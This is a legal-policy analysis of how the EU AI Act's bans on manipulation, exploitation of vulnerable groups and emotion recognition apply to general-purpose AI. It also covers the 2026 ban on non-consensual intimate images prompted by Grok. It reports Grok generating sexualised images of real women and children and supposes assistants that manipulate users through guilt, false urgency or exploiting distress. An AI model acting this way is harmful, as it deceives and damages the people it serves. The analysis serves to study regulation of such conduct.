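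By December 2022 the Council's version of the Act had a separate part for general-purpose AI systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to a general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way, but only after the Commission had adopted a further act specifying how. A maker could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided that it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The scheme would have done little about manipulation, because companionship and ordinary sales talk were not on the high-risk list. The requirements would not have applied to an assistant sold only for those uses.

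ChatGPT made the subject urgent for Parliament. Its amendments used the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, including some for which nobody specifically developed it. They would have applied to every such model, whether a company sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it over the internet or released it under an open-source licence. Before marketing the model, its provider would have had to:

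- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- examine its training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model throughout development, with independent experts involved in the evaluation;
- write documentation and instructions that would let other firms comply with their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
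- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate text, images or sound would also have had to disclose that people were dealing with AI, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, and build in "adequate safeguards" against content that breaches EU law. These are all conduct rules that do not depend on what a customer later does with the model.

Parliament argued that a firm building on someone else's model has no say in how the model was trained and little bargaining power over its maker, yet the Commission's proposal would have placed most of the legal duties on that firm. The software company in the running example, which licenses a model and turns it into a companion, is in this position. Parliament also wanted model makers that sell access online to keep cooperating with such firms for as long as the makers provide that access. It admitted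 that methods for outside audits were still immature, so it relied heavily on the makers' own assessments, with independent evaluators taking part.

Members of Parliament also proposed a general conduct rule. It would have required all operators working on AI systems or foundation models to make their "best efforts" to follow principles such as respect for human dignity and personal autonomy. But under the amendment these principles created no new obligations, so an authority could hardly have used them against a manipulative product. The final law includes them only as guidance in a recital.

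### The three-country paper and the deal

Late in the talks, the three largest EU countries, France, Germany and Italy, objected to binding duties on models. Their joint paper, which became public through the press in November 2023, favoured "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). There would be no penalties at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model.

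The governments' main argument was that risk comes from what people do with AI. TechInformed quotes their claim that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They could fairly say that this had been the Commission's original design. They also opposed what they called "un-tested norms", which was reasonable because Parliament had acknowledged that audit methods were still developing. But the argument about applications is weak where the model itself has learned to deceive, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about training implies.

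Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were developing their own foundation models, pressed for lighter rules. France had moved away from the approach it had promoted as chair of the Council eighteen months earlier. DigitalEurope, the technology industry's trade association in Brussels, sided with the companies and wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk uses. But a group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that an Act without rules for foundation models would be remembered as a historic failure.

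The December deal divided general-purpose models into two tiers. Every maker must document its model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

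The three governments did not get their way on binding law, because the duties are mandatory and the Commission can fine companies that breach them. They did obtain a role for codes, through the voluntary Code of Practice, and they gained, or at least benefited from, a large reduction in scope. Parliament's text would have required the maker of any foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The final law requires only the makers of upper-tier models to assess and mitigate risks. The maker of a small model that exploits its users' anxieties may satisfy the chapter on models with accurate paperwork and a copyright policy, and any remedy has to come from the ban or from other laws.

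The negotiators also dropped the duty to build in safeguards against unlawful content, which was under consideration in 2023 for generative models in general. In 2026, legislators adopted a similar safeguard condition for AI systems that produce intimate images without consent.

### How the bargaining changed the two tools

The number of product bans rose from four prohibited practices in the Commission's proposal to eight in the final law. García Majado describes the drafting as progressively restrictive for this reason, with Parliament as the main driver. But negotiators narrowed the new bans where they affected policing, and the emotion-recognition ban ended up covering only half of its original settings. When a ban names a specific use, those who would lose from it know this early on. Police forces and interior ministries could ask for an exemption in plain terms, and negotiators could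 grant it by deleting a few words.

The manipulation ban fared differently because it named no use and threatened no particular industry, except perhaps advertising, which was given reassurance. Opponents therefore had less to delete. The drafters could extend the ban to new techniques and unintended effects, and they made it acceptable by adding conditions instead of exempting sectors. The Commission's text would have required an authority to find a subliminal technique, which hardly anyone uses. Under the final text, an authority can act against many more techniques, but the added conditions mean it has more to prove in each case.

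General-purpose models seem to have had almost no influence on either ban. The Council had already settled on the "objective or effect" test, probably the most important change for chatbots, when ChatGPT had been public for less than a week. Parliament's recital on manipulation discusses brain-computer interfaces, personality traits and advertising, but neither it nor the recital on emotion recognition mentions foundation models. Parliament's list of duties for model makers, in turn, covers risks to health, rights and democracy but does not name manipulation.

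Parliament connected general-purpose systems with the high-risk rules. A company that substantially modified such a system in a way that made it high-risk would have taken on the duties of a provider. The Commission would have had to consider a system's general capabilities, independent of its intended purpose, when updating the high-risk list. Parliament's amendments to the bans contain no comparable provision. Members may have discussed the connection in private, and a concession on models may have been traded for one on bans, since both were negotiated in the same December session, but the wording of the prohibitions shows no sign of this. The Act therefore took effect without a rule on when a general-purpose system falls under a ban, and the Commission had to address the question in later guidelines.

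Access Now's request for a way to update the bans partly succeeded. The final law requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, but the Commission cannot change that list by itself, as it can the high-risk list within set limits.

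## The 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images and its test for general-purpose systems

In 2026 the EU added the first rule on general-purpose systems to the AI Act's bans, and the rule concerned sexual images. It was prompted by Grok, a chat assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI that also writes code and edits pictures. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok for sexualised versions of photographs of women, and in some cases of children, and Grok posted the results publicly. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The British regulator Ofcom opened another under British law.

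EU governments were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025, before the scandal. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists no new ban among the proposal's main changes, so any ban had to be added during the negotiations.

### Spain, France and Finland

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (5 March 2026) collects the views of 21 governments. Spain called a new ban a "red line", citing the mass spread of intimate images made with Grok, which it dated to December 2024, apparently a slip for 2025. Spain's draft covered realistic content that placed identifiable people in intimate, sexual or "otherwise private" contexts without their explicit consent. It borrowed two conditions from the manipulation ban. The system had to have the objective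 or the effect of creating a false appearance, and significant harm to the person had to be at least reasonably likely.

Spain's draft would have covered Grok whatever xAI had intended, because it used the word "effect". But an authority would have had to establish the likely harm. The draft also made no allowance for precautions, so a company with excellent filters might have broken the law if one determined user got past them.

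France proposed to ban systems "designed to" generate or alter sexually explicit content without consent, and systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material. It argued that the Digital Services Act stops the spread of child abuse material on large platforms but not its generation, and that criminal law mostly acts after the event. Its draft would have worked well against "nudification" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs. But xAI could have argued that it designed Grok as a general assistant, so the draft would probably not have covered the product that started the debate.

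Finland opposed adding any ban to the package. It argued that new prohibited practices would make the law less predictable and delay amendments that companies needed well before August 2026, when many of the Act's duties were scheduled to start. Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want to hold up the package, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law.

### Where the foreseeability test came from

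The final law solves the problem in France's draft by also covering systems that foreseeably produce the forbidden images. Only the Council's position contained this foreseeability test, though some secondary accounts credit both institutions with it. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) correctly notes that both institutions wanted to spare systems with adequate safeguards.

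The dates also favour the Council. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), dated 6 March, lists the changes article by article and includes none to the prohibitions. The record of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates its negotiating mandate to 12 March, for a meeting of ambassadors the next day. The Council therefore seems to have settled its wording within a week. In a side-by-side table of the mandates circulated by vbw, a Bavarian business association, the Council's recital covers systems for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack effective safeguards.

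Parliament's committees voted on 18 March. Their report, issued by the European Parliament the next day, banned systems that generate such images and exempted firms with "effective safety measures", but did not mention foreseeability. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* says the members leading the file were adding a ban "like the Council". An individual member may have suggested a foreseeability test earlier, but the Council was the first institution to include one in its official position.

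| Text | When it covers a general-purpose assistant | Must an authority show harm? | Role of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's draft | The assistant has the effect of creating the false appearance | Yes, significant harm or its likelihood | None |
| France's draft | Its maker designed it for such content | No | None |
| Council, 13 March | The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible | No | Effective safeguards keep it outside the ban |
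| Parliament, 26 March | It generates such images | No | Effective measures exempt the firm |
| Final law | The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible | No | Reasonable and adequate safeguards keep it outside the ban |

The difference between Parliament's wording and the Council's could have affected who had to prove what in court. Under Parliament's, a firm would probably have had to prove that it qualified for the exemption, whereas the Council's makes the lack of safeguards part of the violation, so the authority presumably has to prove it.

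The negotiators kept the Council's structure but replaced "effective" with "reasonable and adequate", which is easier for companies to meet. They also required firms to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, similar to Parliament's proposal that firms prevent misuse continuously. They dropped a sentence in the Council's recital saying that an outcome could still be reproducible if it took special prompts or repeated attempts. The final article still supports that reading, since its test is only whether the outcome is possible "without requiring significant technical modification", but a company now has more room to argue that an outcome isn't reproducible if it takes many attempts.

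Parliament had approved its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The institutions reached a deal on 7 May, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the August deadline that had worried Finland. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok images. This is fast for EU legislation and weakens the objection that legislators cannot keep a list of bans up to date. But the governments could add this ban to a package they were already hurrying to finish, and there may be no such package when the next gap in the list appears.

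### How the test works

The regulation adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers intimate material made without consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, for example for police work. Paragraph 1a limits both prohibitions (official text on EUR-Lex). An authority assessing a provider would work through four questions.

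1. *Does the system generate or manipulate the forbidden material?* For point (ba), this means realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Paragraph 1b excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing picture.
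2. *Is that the system's intended purpose?* If so, the provider may not market it.
3. *If not, is the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome?* The cause may lie in the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. If users could get the material only by significantly modifying the system, the ban does not apply.
4. *Does the system lack reasonable and adequate safeguards?* They must reliably prevent the outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that comes to light. The ban applies only if they fall short.

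Recital 12, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces in full, gives examples of safeguards:

- data cleaning, which removes unsuitable material from the training data;
- refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests;
- safe prompt design and output controls;
- runtime prompt guardrails, which check requests while the system is in use;
- content classification and filtering;
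- usage restrictions;
- abuse detection;
- notice and action mechanisms, through which people report material and the provider responds.

A model's developer is best placed to clean its training data and train it to refuse, while a software firm that licenses the model can mainly add filters and restrictions. xAI makes both the model and the assistant, so it could use every safeguard on the list.

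According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is more lenient than the article's, which uses the word "reliably". It does not make a company liable for every image its safeguards miss, but it sets no limit on how many failures are acceptable. The recital also takes account of how a company releases its system. A provider that runs an assistant on its own website can watch for misuse and intervene, but one that has published an open-source system has less control over the copies.

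A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, which includes getting around the safeguards of a lawful system. The ban does not cover accidental output or lawful work with a system whose provider should have protected it better, such as a retailer's use of a badly protected assistant to write product descriptions. The AI Act also does not cover a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, because private users are not deployers, so his conduct is left to criminal law.

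The ban also leaves out some humiliating images. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so an assistant that edits a photo to show a stranger in a bikini may remain lawful. This exclusion keeps clothes-fitting apps and much ordinary photo editing out of the ban, but it also means the ban does not protect some victims.

The law acts as a product ban on nudification apps, because selling a tool for undressing people without their consent is unlawful however carefully it is operated. It acts as a conduct rule for general-purpose assistants, which are lawful only with adequate safeguards. An app's maker gains nothing by relabelling it as a general photo editor, since the safeguard condition would then apply. In Kaplow's terms, the legislators defined the outcome in advance, as a rule does, and left the precautions open, as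 a standard does. Companies therefore know what to prevent and can change their methods as the technology changes.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission's AI Office would handle a case against Grok, since it supervises assistants whose provider also makes the underlying model and those inside very large platforms. There is almost no enforcement experience yet, so nobody knows how strictly authorities and courts will read "reasonable and adequate".

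### Carrying the condition over to manipulation

A similar provision on manipulation could make a system unlawful if harmful manipulation were a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacked adequate safeguards. The Commission's guidelines already come close to this, but a provision in the Act would bind courts and plainly cover manipulation that a system had learned by itself.

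Many of the safeguards in recital 12 have counterparts for manipulative AI. A model maker could remove manipulative sales scripts from its training data and train the model not to exploit distress. The firm that builds an assistant could prohibit its customers from instructing it to keep lonely people talking.

The main objection is that manipulation is much harder to recognise than an intimate image, which a filter can often detect in a single output and block. A companion chatbot's request that its user stay a little longer may be kind once but manipulative after dozens of repetitions. Whether it is manipulative depends on how it affects the user's choices, and the same words may affect two people differently. A filter would have nothing definite to look for, and an inspector could not reproduce the violation by typing a prompt.

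This contrast is real but smaller than it seems, because the lawfulness of an intimate image depends on whether the person in it consented, which the image does not show. Recital 12 therefore expects providers of systems intended to make such images to use a means of distribution that lets them reliably collect and demonstrate consent. The legislators were willing to require a procedure to regulate a wrong that cannot be fully identified from the output.

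The best answer to the objection is to define the outcome as a pattern across many conversations. In a hypothetical test with invented figures, a tester plays the same customer script to the retailer's assistant 2,000 times, half in a calm voice and half in an anxious one. The assistant offers the expensive protection plan in 10% of the calm conversations and 40% of the anxious ones. The difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.8, which is too large to attribute to chance. A single conversation could not establish this pattern, but it is reproducible, and a provider able to run the same test could have foreseen it. For a companion chatbot, the tester could simulate users who try to say goodbye and count how often the chatbot tries to make them feel guilty.

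Such tests measure what a system does, and only indirectly how it affects people. Because the users are simulated, the tests cannot observe someone becoming lonelier over six months, for example. If an authority also had to prove significant harm to real users, the tests would lose much of their advantage. The legislators dropped Spain's harm condition for images, which they could justify because making such an image without consent is a wrong in itself. Offering someone a protection plan is not wrong in itself, so the safeguard condition would suit a short list of patterns that have little legitimate use, such as secretly timing sales offers to a customer's distress or using guilt to stop a user from leaving. Other manipulation would have to stay under the existing ban, which requires proof of effects and likely harm. Legislators would also have to extend the list as new forms of manipulation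 appeared, and a system might behave better in a test than with customers.

The provider of a general-purpose assistant can block requests for intimate images of strangers and keep most of its business, but the provider of an AI companion may earn less if the companion lets users leave. This gives the companion's provider a reason to set a low standard for adequate safeguards, so an authority would probably have to specify the test and the largest acceptable difference between calm and anxious customers.

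Correcting reported misuse would be harder too. A woman who finds a fake image of herself can report it, but a manipulated customer may be satisfied with her protection plan and report nothing. The provider would have to look for patterns of manipulation in its own conversation records, and privacy law limits how closely it may read them.

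## What the AI Act's bans on manipulation and emotion recognition cover when the system is general-purpose

For intimate images, the AI Act itself contains a test for general-purpose systems. The older bans contain no such test, so companies and authorities look for one in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved the text two days after those bans took effect in February 2025. Under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all official languages. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, every language version became available on 29 July 2025. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out that the guidelines do not cover the bans added in 2026.

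The guidelines apply the bans to any AI system, whether its provider intended it for one purpose or many. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as an extension of Article 5, which does not mention general-purpose systems. That seems overstated, because the article refers to AI systems and a general-purpose system is one. It is much harder to decide when a product with many uses deploys a banned technique or serves a banned purpose.

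### The manipulation ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) forbids manipulation only if several conditions are all met. The European Commission lists four and also requires a causal link, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth.

The bans apply only when someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies it there commercially, even free of charge, and whether customers download it or reach it through a website or a programming interface. Open-source systems are not exempt. "Use" covers every later stage, including unforeseeable misuse. Laboratory research is exempt, even on deliberately manipulative software, but tests under real-world conditions are not. An AI companion company that tests two farewell messages on paying subscribers therefore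 cannot rely on the research exemption.

PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* notes that Article 5 does not mention providers or deployers, and argues that it binds any entity that places a banned system on the market. The Commission discusses only providers and deployers, so it is less certain whether Article 5 binds others, such as importers.

The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. The European Commission also counts drawing a person's attention away from other content and altering their sense of time in ways that cause impatience and dependence. A chat assistant could do either in ordinary conversation. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, for example with background sounds that make users anxious or messages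 tailored to someone's personal data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice in a scam. Telling people they are dealing with AI reduces the risk of deception but does not rule out a breach.

Generative models also produce accidental falsehoods, which developers call hallucinations. The European Commission accepts that these may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has explained the system's limits and added safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. The last condition suits a single-purpose product, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant cannot be sure of meeting it, because people ask such assistants about their symptoms whatever the provider intended.

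The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means impairing an informed choice and so changing the decision. The European Commission draws on consumer law, where the Court of Justice asks only whether a practice is likely to affect a decision, and has held that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. But the AI Act's phrase "thereby causing them to take a decision" suggests that somebody has actually made a decision, and the words "reasonably likely" refer only to the harm. A company could therefore argue that likely distortion is not enough. The Commission's reading is probably better, because the ban also covers systems that have the objective of distorting behaviour, even if they have not yet succeeded.

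Authorities normally judge the effect on an average member of the group a system targets. When the influence is highly personalised, the Commission allows them to look at particular individuals instead. This option is important for general-purpose assistants, because every conversation is different and there may be no typical one.

The resulting harm must be significant, whether it is physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission considers how severe and widespread the harm is, how it accumulates, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not qualify, but short-term effects can count if they occur often. An AI companion that deprived its user of an hour's sleep every night for a year might reach the threshold.

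There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted decision, to the harm. In assessing that link, the Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. A provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his private life that the provider could not know about. The guidelines add that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion, but do not explain how. Opacity could count against the company that built the system, or it could make the authority's case harder to prove.

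### Exploiting age, disability or social and economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must also show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the victim's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission reasons that people in these groups already have less capacity to make such decisions and to protect themselves.

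Age covers children and older people. The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and may include people who are temporarily out of work, deep in debt or of uncertain migration status. It does not include loneliness, which the Commission regards as something anyone may experience.

Cohen (2023) criticised the original proposal because it defined vulnerability by group, whereas AI can find and exploit weaknesses in an individual's decision-making. The final law added social and economic situations but kept the group approach, so the criticism still applies.

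One of the European Commission's examples suggests that the provider of a general-purpose assistant cannot defend itself by saying that it targets no group. In the example, a chatbot talks to a varied public that happens to include migrants, detects their discontent in conversation and pushes them towards extremist views. The system singled out migrants even though the provider did not choose them as a target. By contrast, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the company knows about unlawful discrimination and the serious harm it is likely to cause, and does not correct it.

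Children receive the strongest protection. The Commission considers some risks unacceptable for children even if they are acceptable for adults, and it recommends precaution when the evidence is uncertain. Its examples include a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how much time they spend with it. For an adult without a protected vulnerability, an authority would also have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique and that the person's choice was impaired.

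### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f), the emotion-recognition ban, requires no proof of distortion or harm. Its text doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads it as limited to emotions inferred from such data. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban has a similar scope to the high-risk rules on the same technology. Typed text therefore falls outside the ban, because the words of a message are not a physical or behavioural characteristic of the writer. Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, so an employer's assistant may not infer frustration from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes.

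A court could reject this reading and apply the ban to text, since the article makes no exception for it. A court could also narrow the ban through the concept of biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act defines such data more broadly than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Under a recital of the AI Act, however, the concept should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If courts follow that recital closely, the ban could exclude software that recognises an angry voice but cannot tell whose voice it is.

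General-purpose assistants make it harder to distinguish between analysing words and analysing voice. One assistant may transcribe speech and analyse only the transcript, while another processes the sound directly and responds to words and tone together. The guidelines do not discuss transcribed speech. If an authority treats the transcript like any other text, two assistants that behave almost identically could have different legal positions.

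The AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore finds it unclear whether an employer may use facial expressions to detect that someone plans to resign. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too, and the Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority does the same. Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, so a system may warn a tired driver. Concluding from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but only registering the smile does not.

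The ban on emotion recognition applies at work and in education, and the European Commission interprets both settings broadly. The workplace includes video meetings and recruitment, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. Education includes schooling and training at all levels, as well as admission tests. A language-learning app that reads emotions is lawful for someone learning privately but unlawful when a school requires its students to use it.

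The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not use the results to judge that person's performance. The employer would also have to check whether a less intrusive method would work. These strict readings fit poorly with the Commission's general remark that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. In practice, that remark seems to help companies more under the manipulation ban than under the emotion recognition ban.

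It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems for which emotion recognition is only a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that transcribes meetings and can also infer mood. The guidelines provide at least a partial answer. Exam software that tracks students' eyes is lawful, but it falls under the ban if it also detects anxiety. A system that looks for aggression in a football crowd may unavoidably screen the security staff too, but the Commission leaves it outside the ban because the staff are not its target. The ban therefore depends on whether the system aims to assess workers or students, and it matters little whether emotion recognition is the product's main function.

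### What the guidelines expect of general-purpose providers

The European Commission expects providers not to market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. It derives this duty from the words "placing on the market", which appear in almost all the bans. Providers should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse where feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude banned uses in their contracts and tell deployers how to use and supervise the system. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards.

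The precautions the Commission expects from providers depend on the ban. A chatbot's own behaviour can be manipulative, so the Commission wants its provider to deal with the risk before release, through safe design, technical safeguards, user controls and restrictions on use. The same emotion recognition function is lawful when used on customers but unlawful when used on employees, and the provider may not know where its client is using it. The Commission therefore accepts contract terms that exclude the banned use, along with clear instructions, as the main precautions. A provider that learns of misuse, for instance from a complaint or from checks on a platform it operates, has to respond, but it should not monitor everything its clients do.

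A footnote in the guidelines seems to set a stricter standard. It treats a system at the point of sale as one that infers emotions if it is capable of doing so. Taken alone, the footnote could make many voice assistants unlawful to sell. But the passage on general-purpose systems plainly assumes that providers may sell them with the right exclusions, so capability alone cannot be decisive.

Contractual exclusions do not protect the deployer. An employer that tracks its employees' emotions breaks the law whether or not the terms of use forbid it. An exclusion would presumably not protect a provider either if its sales staff recommended the product for that purpose.

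Missing safeguards alone do not breach the manipulation ban, because an authority must still prove the technique, the distortion and the likely harm. Legislators wrote a safeguard condition for intimate images but not for manipulation. Poor safeguards can still help to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company did too little about it.

### Whether "purposefully" requires a purpose

A company whose assistant learned to manipulate without being instructed to will probably rely on the word "purposefully". People who dispute this word often confuse intending to use a manipulative technique, intending to distort behaviour and intending to cause harm.

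The ban on manipulation does not require intent to cause harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulative practice, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission requires the provider or deployer of manipulative techniques to intend significant harm, but the Commission's guidelines state the opposite. A firm that relied on Privacy World's account would underestimate its legal risk.

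The article does not require an intention to distort behaviour either, because it covers systems with that objective "or the effect". The disagreement is about whether somebody must have chosen the technique in order to manipulate people. On a strict reading they must have, since the word "purposefully" would otherwise add little. Recital 29 offers some support for this reading. It discusses when it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour, which would be odd if intention never mattered.

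The European Commission reads the ban on manipulation more broadly, so that it covers manipulation a system has learned. On this reading, a technique only has to objectively aim to undermine free choice. That aim may be the system's own, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives.

The Commission's reading seems preferable because the strict reading would reward companies for not examining what their systems have learned. The strict reading would also make the word "effect" nearly redundant, because a person who deliberately chooses a manipulative technique usually wants to change behaviour as well. But the Commission's reading depends heavily on its exception for "merely incidental" manipulation by systems with appropriate safeguards, and the guidelines do not define "incidental". If an assistant pressures users in one conversation out of fifty,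 its provider will call this a side effect of training, while an authority may see a pattern that affects thousands of people.

The dispute matters less when the assistant makes false statements, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category and asks only whether false or misleading information is meant to deceive people or has that effect. But "purposefully" could grammatically apply to "deceptive" too, so a court might disagree.

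### The assistant as coach, sales agent and friend

Whether the bans cover the voice-and-camera assistant from the earlier example depends heavily on its role. The table shows it as a coach that reads employees' emotions from their voices, a sales agent that creates false urgency and a friend that discourages its user from saying goodbye.

| Role | Manipulation ban | Ban on exploiting vulnerable groups | Emotion-recognition ban |
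|---|---|---|---|
| Staff coach | Applies only if the coach also manipulates staff and serious harm is likely | Applies only if it exploits, for example, an employee's disability and serious harm is likely | Applies, apart from narrow exceptions |
| Sales agent | Applies if a significant loss is likely | Applies if it exploits, for example, a customer's age or debts and a significant loss is likely | Does not protect customers, but may protect shop staff |
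| Friend | Applies if serious harm is likely | May protect a child, but not an adult who is merely lonely | Does not apply at home |

Whether the AI Act allows an AI staff coach depends on whose emotions it infers and who sees the results. Scoring the emotion in employees' voices and sending the scores to their managers is unlawful, but the narrow allowance for personal training may cover scores that only the employee sees. A call centre that wants to detect angry customers also picks up an employee's voice on every call, so the safest solution is to analyse only the customer's side of the line.

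The employer is liable as the deployer, even if an outside contractor runs the coach on its behalf. Individual managers who act under the employer's control are not deployers. The software firm is also liable if it sells the product for monitoring staff. If it sells a general assistant and excludes this use, its liability probably depends on what it knew and how it responded. An authority could prove most of the case with documents, such as the product's settings, the sales material and records of who opened the scores, and would not need a psychologist's evidence or proof that an employee was harmed.

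The sales agent's false claim that only one washing machine is left probably affects a customer's decision if she would otherwise have compared prices. Whether the AI Act's bans apply then depends on the harm. If she pays 50 euros too much, they are unlikely to apply, and she must rely on consumer law. If the same claim pushes a heavily indebted man into a loan he cannot repay, the harm may well be significant.

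His debts could also bring the case under the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups. The European Commission would decide which ban applies by the dominant aspect of the practice. The manipulation ban takes precedence if the agent makes the same false claim to everyone, and the exploitation ban does if it singles out people in debt. If the agent also reads faces or voices in a shop, the retailer would have to make sure it does not track the sales staff.

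The retailer is liable as the deployer, most clearly if it told the agent to claim that stocks were low. If the agent invented the claim by itself, the software firm may be liable for marketing a system without adequate precautions. The firm could not easily dismiss the claim as a hallucination if the agent's errors nearly always understated the stock, because random mistakes would go in both directions. An authority would therefore want many conversations, the stock records and the retailer's instructions. To prove significant harm, it would also need evidence about the customers' finances.

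Suppose a subscriber says good night to a companion assistant, it replies that it will be miserable without him, and he stays for another hour. One such reply is unlikely to break the law, but months of them could if they make serious harm likely, for example through dependence or lasting sleep loss. The emotion-recognition ban does not apply in his home, but it could apply if his employer supplied the assistant as a staff benefit and the assistant inferred emotions from voices. If the provider intends the assistant to infer emotions from voices or faces, the assistant is a high-risk system even when only private individuals use it, and the provider must meet the requirements for such systems.

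The software firm is liable, since the subscriber is not a deployer. The maker of the underlying model is outside the ban unless it also provides the assistant. The dispute about "purposefully" matters most for the software firm's role. On the Commission's reading, an authority could rely on conversation records and usage data that show a repeated tactic and its effect. On the strict reading, it would need evidence that somebody at the firm chose the tactic. If an internal experiment showed that guilt-inducing farewells lengthened conversations and the firm then kept the farewells, that would be strong evidence.

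Causation would be difficult to prove on either reading. The subscriber may have been lonely or depressed before he opened the app, and the firm will blame that. But outside causes excuse the firm only if they were beyond its control and not reasonably foreseeable. A firm that advertises companionship can hardly claim it did not expect lonely customers. An authority would probably need expert evidence on the subscriber's health and a comparison with similar users whose companion let them leave.

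### Whether the harm threshold is too high

The sales agent and the friend could both manipulate many people without breaking the AI Act, because few of their victims would suffer significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold for the two bans on manipulation and exploitation high and partly subjective. It contrasts the bans with the GDPR, whose fairness principle has no comparable threshold and which data protection authorities have used against manipulative design. García Majado also describes the scope of Article 5's restrictions as limited.

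A lower harm threshold would still leave most advertising outside the ban, although the usual objection is that it would catch ordinary advertisements. These also appeal to emotions and often use personal data, but they do not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or appreciably impair anyone's ability to choose, so they do not meet earlier conditions of the ban. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and advertising has continued under it since 2005.

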